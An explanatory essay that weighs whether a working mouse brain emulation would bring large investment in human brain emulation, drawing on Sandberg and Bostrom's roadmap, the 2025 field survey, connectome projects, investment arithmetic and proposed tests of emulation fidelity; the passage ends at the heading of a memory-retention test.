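# Would a working mouse brain emulation bring large investment in human brain emulation?

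## Whole brain emulation and the mouse's place in it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a model that behaves much as the original did. They have not yet done this for any animal, and the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, is far beyond current methods.

The trigger claim is a forecast that a working mouse brain emulation would cause governments and investors to put large sums into emulating a human brain.

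*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's technical progress, says that emulating a mouse "is likely the milestone that will trigger massive investments in human-scale emulation efforts". The claim appears in a table of the mouse's advantages as a research animal, with no argument for it there. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues know the technical side well, but they have an interest in the field attracting investment. They hope the survey will draw new people into the field, and one of them, Philip Shiu, holds equity in the company Eon Systems.

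### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can run an old computer's software on a new machine by reproducing the old processor, memory, and input and output. The software runs as it did before, even though the program ignores the electrical currents in the original chips. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, applied the term to brains. It says that a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

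Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a brain is in state x(t), receives input I and produces output O(t). One rule determines the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another determines the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Applied strictly, this standard is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically and any copy would soon diverge from the original. They therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

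As an example of a simulation, Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would instead retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have a cut-off, a scale below which a summary can replace the fine detail, as bits replace currents in a computer. They accept that emulation is infeasible if no such cut-off exists. Most of the experts they polled at their 2007 workshop in Oxford placed it somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. The question was still open in 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues listed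 glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and direct electrical links between neurons among the details that may or may not matter.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying a brain requires little understanding of how it produces thought. They think it would be enough to have a complete inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If this further assumption is right, the procedure that copies a mouse brain could in principle copy a human brain if carried out on a much larger scale, which is why the mouse bears on the human case.

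Definitions of whole brain emulation differ in how much of the brain they require. The 2025 survey requires 90% of the neurons. The later web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. It also requires an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types and a model fast enough to follow individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal.

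### What an emulation needs

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom divided whole brain emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. Under their scheme, researchers would work out what each neuron does from its image. Nobody can yet do that reliably, including in mice, so the 2025 survey makes recording a brain's activity a separate step, alongside mapping its wiring and modelling the brain together with a body.

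Functional recording means measuring neurons' activity in a living animal. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when a neuron becomes active, reaches the most cells. It usually samples each cell between 1 and 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch single spikes in many neurons. Electrodes catch every spike, but only from a few hundred to a few thousand cells at once. Researchers need these recordings to set the model parameters that the wiring doesn't determine, and to test the finished model against activity they didn't use to build it. Recordings alone often leave several models equally plausible, so researchers also manipulate neurons directly. In optogenetics, they use light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off and see which others respond.

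Mapping happens after death and produces a connectome, a map of all the brain's neurons and the synapses between them (the junctions across which they signal). Electron microscopy shows the synapses clearly but reveals little about the molecules that determine their strength. Expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve it, keeps molecular labels in place, but no one has yet used it to map a whole mammalian brain at the resolution needed.

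A wiring map alone can give wrong predictions about how signals travel through a nervous system. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on anatomy, because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Modelling combines the two kinds of data. In the simplest spiking model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, incoming signals raise a voltage that leaks back towards rest, and the neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. More detailed models simulate the individual channels through which ions enter and leave the cell. An emulation that learns would also need plasticity rules, which govern how synapses and neurons change with experience. It needs a body too, at least a simulated one, to supply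 sensations and turn the brain's output into movement.

### One brain, from fixation to running model

The brain of one adult female fruit fly has been through the whole sequence. Zheng and colleagues (2018) chemically preserved its structure, cut it into ultrathin sections and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then aligns such images and traces each neuron from one section to the next. It sometimes joins two neurons or splits one, and people have to find and fix these mistakes, which is called proofreading.

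Zheng's team traced 120 neurons as a trial, at 11.2 hours each. At that pace, tracing all of the fly brain's about 140,000 neurons would have taken nearly 800 person-years. Better automatic tracing let the FlyWire project cut the time to 19 minutes a neuron and finish the brain in 33 person-years.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) then used the map to simulate about 127,400 of the neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units. They weighted each connection by its number of synapses and used each neuron's predicted chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. They set the one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse, so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made the motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then agreed with experiment on 91% of 164 predictions.

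That is a striking score for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for grooming. The model's neurons fire only when stimulated, and it has no direct electrical links between cells and no body. No one recorded this fly's neurons while it was alive. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model is a simulation that uses a real wiring map.

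Mouse research has the opposite gap. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, over 14 sessions of 80 minutes, before imaging a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had cleaned the reconstructions of just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

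### Five nervous systems compared

The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues and describes the state of the field in late 2025. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, described the models in much the same way. It reported near-complete but basic models for the worm and the fly, and models of single regions for the mouse.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Recording | Mapping | Modelling |
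|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | about half the neurons | about ten connectomes | models with a simulated body reproduce some movements |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | about 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | several whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished | models of single circuits, one with a body that holds its place in a current |
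| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | whole brain, without separating every cell | proofread maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | whole-brain spiking model |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | up to 1 million cortical neurons, twice a second | 1 mm³ of cortex, little of it proofread | a column of visual cortex, about 230,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1,200,000 mm³ | around 100 neurons from one probe | 1 mm³ of cortex, 104 cells proofread | human-scale runs as tests of computing, without a connectome |

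A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Its volume is between 2,600 and 2,900 times as large based on measured figures, or about 2,400 times as large if one rounds the mouse brain up to 500 mm³.

A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but roughly 11,000 times the volume, because its neurons are larger and more widely spread. The mouse is therefore closer to the fly than to the human in number of neurons, but closer to the human in volume. Volume determines how much tissue microscopes have to image. At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per image point, a fly brain takes up about 80 terabytes and a mouse brain about an exabyte (a million terabytes).

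### Why the mouse

The mouse is a small mammal with a cortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and many of its brain structures have well-studied counterparts in ours. This anatomy separates it from the other animals in the table more than learning does. Mice navigate, form lasting memories of good and bad experiences and keep up social hierarchies, but flies also learn, and even worms can associate an odour with food. Sandberg and Bostrom put a small mammal on their list of milestones to show that the approach could work on mammalian anatomy, and they thought a rat would serve that purpose as well.

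The mouse's main advantage over the rat is the amount of existing research on it. It is the most common model animal in medical research, and scientists have many genetic tools for studying it and extensive data on its cell types and their electrical behaviour. It is still an imperfect stand-in for a person. Zanichelli and colleagues remark that mice would count as legally blind, while people depend heavily on sight.

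Of the five animals, the mouse is also the smallest in which recording every neuron looks physically out of reach. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. For deeper regions, modellers would have to rely on structure-to-function inference, using images and molecular labels of dead tissue to predict how neurons and synapses behave. Human emulation would depend on the same step, and nobody has shown that it works across a whole brain of any size. A mouse emulation built this way would provide evidence about human emulation that emulations of flies or fish, whose brains can be recorded nearly in full, could not.

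### The size of the field

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on any of this directly, and probably no more than 5,000 even if neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. A short summary of their findings, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), says that everyone focused specifically on emulation would fit in a single workshop room.

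Funding for emulation is harder to estimate. The summary gives a figure of about $0.5 billion a year worldwide over the past 20 years, split among many small academic grants, but it describes this as funding for "basic neuroscience", so emulation has presumably received much less. The clearest single commitment to mapping at the scale of a mouse brain is BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. One of these projects, a $33 million effort led from Harvard to map 10 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, apparently lost the agency's support when its priorities changed in early 2025, though the technical work seems to be continuing.

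BRAIN CONNECTS has an average budget of $30 million a year. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost from $100 million to billions of dollars, so even the lowest figure exceeds three years of BRAIN CONNECTS' budget.

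## Why a working mouse emulation might bring large investment

Zanichelli and colleagues state the trigger claim in a single line, so a reader who wants to test it has to supply the argument. Getting from a working mouse to very large spending on human emulation takes something like these premises:

1. Large funders stay away from human brain emulation mainly because they doubt that it can work.
2. They would recognise a working mouse emulation as a success, and it would remove most of their doubt.
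3. The work left after the mouse would be mainly a matter of scale, which money can buy.
4. Human emulation would be worth a great deal, and whoever paid for it could keep enough of that value to justify the cost.
5. Nothing cheaper would have supplied the same benefits first.

The first three premises are about whether human emulation would work, and the last two are about whether it would be profitable. An investor could watch an emulated mouse learn a maze, conclude that a human emulation was possible, and still decline to fund one because they expected competitors to end up with the profits.

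Some evidence supports the idea that doubt limits investment. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that many neuroscientists think human emulation is beyond current technology and computing power. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a meeting of about thirty researchers, also describes neuroscientists as sceptical. But it also lists a preference for short-term scientific goals among the obstacles to progress, and a mouse emulation wouldn't obviously change that preference.

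### Who has made the argument

No one appears to have published the full argument that a working mouse emulation would bring large investment in human emulation. The closest argument is about insects. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) proposed building virtual insects, each with a detailed model of the nervous system and a rougher model of the body. Collins thought these would "galvanize" scientists, businesspeople and policymakers into pursuing human emulation. Once an insect emulation had shown that whole brain emulation was possible, funders might stop seeing human emulation as too ambitious to deserve large sums.

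Collins supports the technical half of this with numbers. Simulating a fruit fly's brain with detailed neuron models would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a honeybee's about ten times as many, while the fastest supercomputers of the time could perform up to 2 × 10¹⁷. But the paper cites no case in which a small demonstration led to funding for a much larger project, and it doesn't explain why a policymaker impressed by a virtual fly would pay to emulate a human brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

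Other writers have had similar hopes for other animals. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* treats the roundworm *C. elegans* as the simplest animal in which to seek a proof of concept. Clark's (2026) *The First whole-brain emulation*, a March mailing-list post about a fly model that moved a simulated body, repeats an unattributed claim that the mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind". The claim is weak evidence about the science, but it shows how easily people can argue from a fly to a mouse, as they might from a mouse to a human.

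These claims compete. If a worm or fly emulation is enough to persuade investors, large spending will begin before a mouse emulation exists. The mouse can be the trigger only if it adds something else that investors care about. It would arguably be technically different, because it would rely on structure-to-function inference, as a human emulation would. It is less clear whether the people who control large budgets would see why that matters. They might be more impressed that a mouse is a mammal.

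In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom asked when the potential of emulation would be clear enough to attract "major economic actors". They said it was unclear how far the field would have to advance, and they didn't name an animal whose emulation would be enough. They thought investors would probably want solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible path to profit. An automated system that turned a piece of tissue into an accurate model might count as such a demonstration, even without a mouse emulation. The roadmap also places the emulation of a large mammal between the mouse and the human, to learn more about safety and about how well memory, skills and individuality survive the process. A cautious investor could take that as a reason to wait for the larger animal.

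In the same passage, Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to expand scanning and computing fairly easily, but to do much less to close gaps in the understanding of neurons. If investors arrived after researchers had solved the basic problems, their money would enlarge demonstration projects that already worked. So the third premise depends on how much neuroscience researchers had settled by emulating the mouse. The survey's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), warns that both mouse and human brains raise challenges "beyond sheer scale".

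### When there would be time for a trigger

A working mouse emulation can bring investment in human emulation only if it arrives while human emulation still lacks funding. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives some idea of when that would happen by generating 100,000 possible futures. For each future, the model randomly draws the amount of computing that a human brain requires, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future price of computing, and the time researchers take to develop scanning and to learn how to turn scans into models. In the model, human emulation arrives once the computing is affordable and both the scanning and the modeling methods are ready.

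Computing arrived last in 56% of the futures. Small-animal emulations would then show that the method worked long before anyone could run a human brain, so investors would have good evidence and something to spend money on. Neuroscience arrived last in 35%. In those futures, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress. Computers would already be powerful enough, and a human emulation might follow the mouse so quickly that there would be little need for massive investment. Scanning came last in 8%. Sandberg warns that these percentages depend heavily on the model, whose inputs are largely his own guesses, and they are better read as a way to distinguish the cases than as probabilities.

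In the model, a mouse emulation would give investors the most warning in futures where computing power is the last required technology to arrive. The hardware for the first human emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion in those futures, and Sandberg estimates that emulations begin to compete with human workers at roughly $1 million each. The first human emulations would therefore be too expensive to replace anyone, and investors would have to wait for cheaper computers before earning much.

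### What human emulation would be worth, and to whom

The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest case that emulations would be valuable. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he assumes that they exist and uses standard theories from the physical and social sciences to work out what the world would then be like. At the 2023 workshop, he predicted that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people, that they would run much faster than humans, and that the transition would take less than a decade (summarised by Foresight Institute).

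Human brain emulations would be valuable because they could be copied. It takes decades to raise and train a surgeon or an engineer, who can then do only one job at a time. Once that person had been emulated, each additional worker with the same skills would cost only the hardware and electricity to run it. Employers would keep adding copies until the next one earned no more than it cost. As a hypothetical example, if a million copies each earned $200,000 a year more than they cost to run, their owner would make $200 billion a year.

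But the owner would have trouble keeping that margin. Hanson expects emulations to work long hours for subsistence wages, because when anyone can add workers by copying them, competition pushes pay down towards the cost of running a copy. Customers and the owners of the computers would benefit from cheaper work, but a company that had spent $50 billion developing emulations would lose the margin it had hoped to live on. Hanson's argument strongly supports a large total payoff, but it suggests that the original funder would not receive much of it unless that funder could keep rivals out for several years.

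Sandberg and Bostrom also asked what early developers could own and how long their investment would remain secure. They concluded that a firm would be unlikely to pursue the project without good prospects of preferential ownership. Patents would give limited help because they normally last 20 years from filing. If human emulation came 15 years after the mouse, a method patented with the mouse would have about five years left. Trade secrets might last longer, but a demonstration convincing enough to win over one investor would also show every competitor that the approach worked.

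Policy could weaken ownership further. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour developing emulation through open science and free software, because they think openness would make the technology safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations. They accept that openness could make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Open development would help researchers check one another's work, but private investors could no longer hope to own the software, only the scanning facilities, computers and scans.

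A developer might also not be allowed to own its emulated workers. At the 2023 workshop, the philosopher Robert Long treated human emulations as an easy case for moral concern because they would be so similar to people. If the law took the same view, an emulation might have the right to keep its wages, refuse work, and decide whether anyone could copy it. The developer could still charge for hardware or make contracts with the people it scanned, but it couldn't simply collect the income of a million workers. A forecast that counts all of that income as the developer's depends on laws that many countries might reject.

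The economic case also requires a human brain emulation that can do a job, and most jobs involve learning. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (Dalrymple, Sandberg, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue about David Dalrymple's uploading plan, raises the possibility of an emulation that resembles the patient H.M., who couldn't form new memories. That could happen if the software left out the plasticity rules. Such an emulation might still be useful for short tasks, particularly if its operators could restart it from the same state each time, but it would be a poor substitute for an employee.

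#### Life extension

Some people would pay for an emulation of themselves, as a backup or as a way to survive death. Jacob Cannell, another speaker at the workshop, said the two main motives for emulation were the continuation of personal identity, or immortality, and the use of uploaded workers. Demand from people who want to survive avoids part of the problem with wages, because a cheaper copy of somebody else would not meet their need.

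The cost of scanning is a greater obstacle to life extension than to supplying an economy with workers, because life extension requires a new scan for every customer. A company supplying workers might need only a few excellent scans, which it could copy indefinitely. The participants in the dialogue estimated what one scan would take with expansion microscopy. They assumed a human central nervous system of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded 11 times in each direction to about 1.9 cubic metres of tissue. A microscope that covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about six million years. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion before research and running costs. The microscopes could be reused, but each further scan would take another ten years.

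Faster methods could change this completely. The dialogue also gives a figure of about $3 billion for equipment that uses X-rays from particle accelerators, if the shapes and sizes of synapses reveal the receptor molecules that the X-rays can't distinguish. Even then, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, demand for digital immortality would depend on the price and on whether people's concerns about identity can be met. A mouse emulation could show that some memories and habits survive scanning, but it wouldn't settle whether a prospective customer should regard his own emulation as a continuation of his life or as a very good copy.

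### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how the premises fit together. Suppose an investor must pay $50 billion now for an attempt at human emulation. The investor receives $1 trillion in 15 years if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investor discounts future money at 10% a year.

At that rate, $1 trillion in 15 years is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.1¹⁵ today, or about $239 billion. A $50 billion investment therefore breaks even if the chance of success is about 21% ($50 billion ÷ $239 billion).

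Suppose that before any mouse emulation works, the investor gives the human attempt a 5% chance of success. How far a working mouse emulation raises that chance depends on two probabilities: that the mouse emulation would work if the human attempt would succeed, and that it would work if the human attempt would fail. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, a working mouse emulation is nine times as likely in the first case. The investor's odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, a chance of about 32%, and the investment is now worth making. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 19, a chance of about 7%, and the investor still declines.

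The claim that a mouse emulation would trigger large investment holds only if one would be hard to achieve unless human emulation were achievable too. If the chance that a human attempt would succeed starts at 5%, a working mouse emulation must be about five times as likely if that attempt would succeed as if it would fail. Some mouse emulations would not meet that standard. Participants at the 2023 workshop proposed a "lo-fi" mouse upload for about $10 million, meant to avoid resolving all of the neuroscience. Researchers would record video and audio throughout a mouse's life, use machine learning to build a virtual twin, and scan the connectome to check it. Such a twin might behave very convincingly but provide little evidence that anyone could reconstruct a human mind from preserved tissue.

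The effect of a mouse emulation on investment depends as much on investors' initial estimates as on the mouse result. Even with the stronger evidence, only investors who initially give human emulation between about a 3% and 21% chance of success change their minds. Investors above that range should already be funding human emulation, and those below it would still refuse after seeing the mouse. With the weaker evidence, the range shrinks to between 15% and 21%. If most investors start at 1%, even a major scientific success in mice could persuade very few of them.

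The required chance of success is also very sensitive to the financial assumptions. Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption changed | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 8% |
| Discount rate of 20% | 77% |
| Payoff after 25 years | 54% |
| Captured payoff of $500 billion | 42% |
| Captured payoff of $200 billion | impossible, since even certain success would lose money |

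After the stronger mouse result, the investor's chance of success is 32%, which is high enough to make the investment profitable only in the first two rows. The last row weakens the case for private investment most. If human emulation created trillions of dollars of value but the developer kept only $200 billion, no animal experiment could make the investment profitable on these terms.

Competition from other technologies has a similar effect. If another technology had a 50% chance of supplying the whole payoff first, the expected payoff would halve and the required chance of success would double to 42%. Under the original assumptions, a 35% chance of such a rival would cancel the effect of even the stronger mouse result. At the 2023 workshop, Cannell argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people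 can).

### Who pays for the mouse

The example leaves out the cost of the mouse emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects emulating either a mouse or a human brain to need "an enormous investment". The claim that a mouse emulation would trigger large investment is therefore partly circular, because a large investment would have to come first.

An investor who believed the favourable version of the example might have good reason to fund the mouse emulation. With a starting chance of 5% and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, the mouse has a 14% chance of working. If it works, the human project is worth about $27 billion more than it costs, and if it doesn't, the investor needn't fund the human project. Finding out is therefore worth about $3.8 billion, or about $1.5 billion today if the mouse took ten years and delayed everything else by as long. The mouse programme would have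 to cost less than that to be worth starting. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost of a project for a brain of under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a mouse would presumably cost a good deal more.

So far the clearest commitment to mapping at that scale is BRAIN CONNECTS, which is publicly funded. Perhaps private investors haven't considered the idea, or think a mouse emulation would cost too much. But they may instead start from a probability far below 5%, expect a mouse emulation to reveal little about humans, or doubt that they could keep the payoff. If so, a successful mouse emulation would have to overcome the same objections, and it couldn't resolve the doubt about keeping the payoff. With likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6, paying for the mouse emulation is worth nothing to this investor, because neither success nor failure would change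 the decision about the human project.

Real projects also spend in stages, so a single result is less likely to trigger the whole investment. In the davidad dialogue, one participant says that 15 years and about $500 billion "ain't an easy sell". The route they discuss begins with six microscopes and small test systems, then moves to 60, 600 and 6,000 microscopes as each stage succeeds. Costs might fall along the way. If the price fell by 20% each time production doubled, the last of 600,000 microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first. Funding would then grow with each result, and a mouse emulation would be one of several reasons to continue.

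The dialogue lists projects to start with a first $1 billion: methods for labelling membrane proteins, an X-ray facility for brain imaging, lab-grown clusters of human neurons, software that predicts activity from structure, robotic assembly of microscopes, and the completion of a *C. elegans* emulation. A mouse emulation is not on the list. The people behind the list want human emulation as soon as possible, and with a billion dollars they would start with the components and human tissue.

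#### Funders who don't need a profit

Governments can count benefits that companies would never collect, and they may discount the future less heavily. In the table, a 3% discount rate lowers the required chance of success to 8%. The argument is therefore more promising for public funding than for private investment. But a government may care most about medicine and basic science, and a mouse emulation would already meet some of those needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list an ideal test bed for experiments among the benefits of brain emulation. A health agency that had a mouse emulation to experiment on might prefer to fund many more, including models of particular diseases, before funding a human emulation.

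Some donors are instead motivated by the risks of advanced AI, which Dalrymple's plan is meant to help with by running human researchers as software at higher speed. These donors care more about when emulation arrives than who owns it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, roughly estimates the benefit and concludes that investing $100 million before artificial general intelligence is probably not cost-effective. In its estimate, most of the value comes from a narrow case where governments have agreed to a global moratorium on AI and emulation has time to mature.

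Partial success may also put such donors off. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that work towards emulation could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation but doesn't copy it faithfully. A technology company might welcome neuromorphic AI as an early product and invest after a mouse emulation for that reason, which has little to do with human emulation. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, while solving anything from 5% to 95% of them would be bad, because the results would speed up AI first. A working mouse emulation would probably fall within that range, so a donor who accepted the argument might cut support.

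## What would count as a working mouse emulation

A "working" mouse emulation could be a model whose neurons fire in realistic patterns, or a copy of one particular mouse that remembers where it used to find food. An investor would learn far more about human emulation from a copy that kept the mouse's memory than from realistic firing. The field has no agreed standard, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of one among the main problems for its next phase.

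### The 2008 success levels

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a scale of success that starts with an inventory of the brain's components. They had human brains in mind, but levels 1 to 5 apply to a mouse with little change.

| Level | Requirement | What observers would see in a mouse project |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the objects at one size scale, with their properties and interactions | A catalogue of the mouse's neurons and synapses, with measurements of how each kind behaves |
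| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | About an exabyte of images from one mouse |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined | An entry for every neuron in the scanned mouse, giving its connections and properties |
| 3. Functional emulation | A substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species | A running model with activity like that of deep sleep or waking |
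| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of typical behaviour and learning | A simulated mouse that explores, grooms, avoids danger and learns new tasks |
| 5. Individual emulation | More like the original brain than any other, with most of its memories and skills | A simulated mouse that someone familiar with the original can recognise |

Sandberg and Bostrom don't count a scan or a database as an emulation, though they think both would be useful. They list three outcomes above level 5: an emulation that can fill a social role such as a job, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original. They set these aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and a mouse emulation would provide little evidence about any of them.

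The scale assumes that a parts list and a scan at the right level of detail make the higher levels possible, so researchers could learn from a mouse project even if it failed. If their database seemed complete but the running model never produced anything like sleep or waking, either the database lacked some important detail or their rules for the neurons were wrong.

Researchers might also produce mouse-like behaviour without scanning any particular mouse. They could combine measurements from hundreds of animals into one typical brain, attach it to a simulated body and tune it until it behaved like a mouse. Sandberg and Bostrom call this an organism simulation, and they don't count it as an emulation because it doesn't reproduce an individual mouse. An observer who watched only the behaviour might not be able to tell it from an emulation.

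The trigger claim requires a level 5 mouse emulation, at least if investors are to have good reasons for their decision. The economic case for human emulation relies on copying people who already have valuable skills. A species-generic human emulation would have a person's capacity to learn but not a surgeon's training, so its developer would still have to educate it. The need for individual memories is even clearer for customers who hope to survive as emulations. A level 4 mouse emulation would not show whether the scan had captured anything the original mouse had learned.

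The trigger claim is a forecast of what funders will do, and some might pay for human brain emulation after seeing a lively level 4 mouse. But they would be assuming that individual memories can also be copied. Even the 2008 roadmap did not expect a mouse emulation to show this, and looked to larger mammals for more information about how well memories and skills survive.

Level 5 may also require a more detailed model. At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala argued that capturing what is specific to one brain would require at least a network of spiking neurons. Other participants thought the model would also need to include the electrical properties of the cells' membranes.

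### The 2025 threshold

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by how researchers build it. It needs the wiring map, cell types and speed described earlier, as well as model neurons at least as detailed as simple integrate-and-fire units.

The web edition's threshold for a "whole brain" is 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume. For a mouse, that is about 66.5 million neurons and roughly 400 to 440 cubic millimetres of tissue. Neurons are much denser in some regions than in others, so without the volume condition, a project could meet the threshold while skipping a large, sparse region.

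A project could still omit 3.5 million neurons, 25 times as many as a fruit fly has. The emulated mouse might behave almost normally if the missing cells were scattered evenly, but probably wouldn't if they included the small clusters that control hunger or sleep. The threshold is a reasonable way to rule out models of single regions, but it can't replace a test of behaviour.

Zanichelli and colleagues also leave learning out of their list. They grade plasticity separately, from synapses that never change to networks that grow and prune connections, so a model with fixed synapses could apparently qualify as a minimal emulation. It would not meet Sandberg and Bostrom's level 4, which requires the full learning capacity of the species. An organism simulation, by contrast, might learn well without containing any individual animal's connectome.

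Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation can meet their minimum without being accurate. They measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match a real brain. An investor would want to see both, because correct behaviour is better evidence for the scanning method when the scan produced it.

### Tests of the running model

Researchers can test the reconstruction software before they scan a mouse brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest growing an artificial network in software, cutting it into virtual slices and using the reconstruction software to recover the wiring from them. Researchers already know how the artificial network is wired, so they can count the mistakes. This test catches tracing errors, but it can't show whether the model's neurons behave like real ones.

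#### Predicting neural activity

To test the emulated neurons, researchers would record a mouse's brain activity while the mouse watched films, listened to sounds or moved around. They would then scan the same brain and build the emulation without using some of the recordings. Finally, they would give the emulation the same films and sounds and compare its activity with the unused recordings.

The emulation shouldn't have to match the mouse's neural activity perfectly, because the neurons respond a little differently each time the mouse sees the same film. Suppose the activity on two viewings has a correlation of 0.6. A perfect copy with its own noise would also score about 0.6 against either viewing. A score of 0.3 would mean the emulation had missed much of what was predictable.

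This test can cover only a small part of the mouse brain, since even the largest recordings reach about 1.4% of its neurons, all in the cortex. For most of the brain, researchers would have to judge the emulation indirectly, from its behavior.

#### Stimulation and lesions

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the survey, calls for tests of how models respond to controlled disturbances, alongside tests of neural activity and behaviour. Researchers could use light to silence a group of neurons in a living mouse and measure how its choices change. They would then scan the mouse's brain, find each of those neurons in the scan, and silence them in the emulation. The modellers would have to make their prediction before seeing how the living mouse responded.

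Permanent damage is harder to use, since a lesion would spoil the brain researchers want to copy. They could instead damage a region in other mice and remove the same region from the emulation. That would show whether the loss affects the emulation as it generally affects mice, but not whether it would have affected the copied mouse in the same way.

These tests are a good way to tell an emulation from a simulation. A model can produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism, but it would then probably go wrong in different ways from a real brain when someone interfered with it. The tests can also be very demanding. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so even one badly modelled cell could sometimes matter.

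#### Behaviour in a simulated body

To test behaviour, researchers would put the emulation in a simulated body and compare its walking, grooming, feeding and exploration with films of the original mouse. The body must be accurate enough not to distort the comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom's ideal is a simulated body that would "fool" a real animal connected to it.

A simulated body often has its own control software, so observers would need to know how much of the movement came from the brain model, as with the fruit fly model that moved a simulated body in 2026. One check is to scramble the brain model's connections and run the simulation again. If the body still walks and grooms convincingly, its behaviour provides little evidence about the brain model.

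#### Learning something new

At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome distinguished memories formed before uploading from those formed afterwards. The Foresight Institute record gives no further detail, but the two need different tests, because an emulation without plasticity rules could recall old memories and still be unable to form new ones.

If living mice take about five days to learn a task, the emulation should take about five simulated days, make similar mistakes while learning and remember the task a week later. Learning it in ten simulated minutes would count against the emulation, because it would suggest that the developers had added an ordinary machine-learning method that learns in a way mice don't.

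### A retention test with numbers

The most direct test of level 5 is whether the emulation retains old memories. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest this test for a snail or an insect, where researchers could train the animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation still gave the trained responses. They don't specify an experiment, but one for mice might go as follows.

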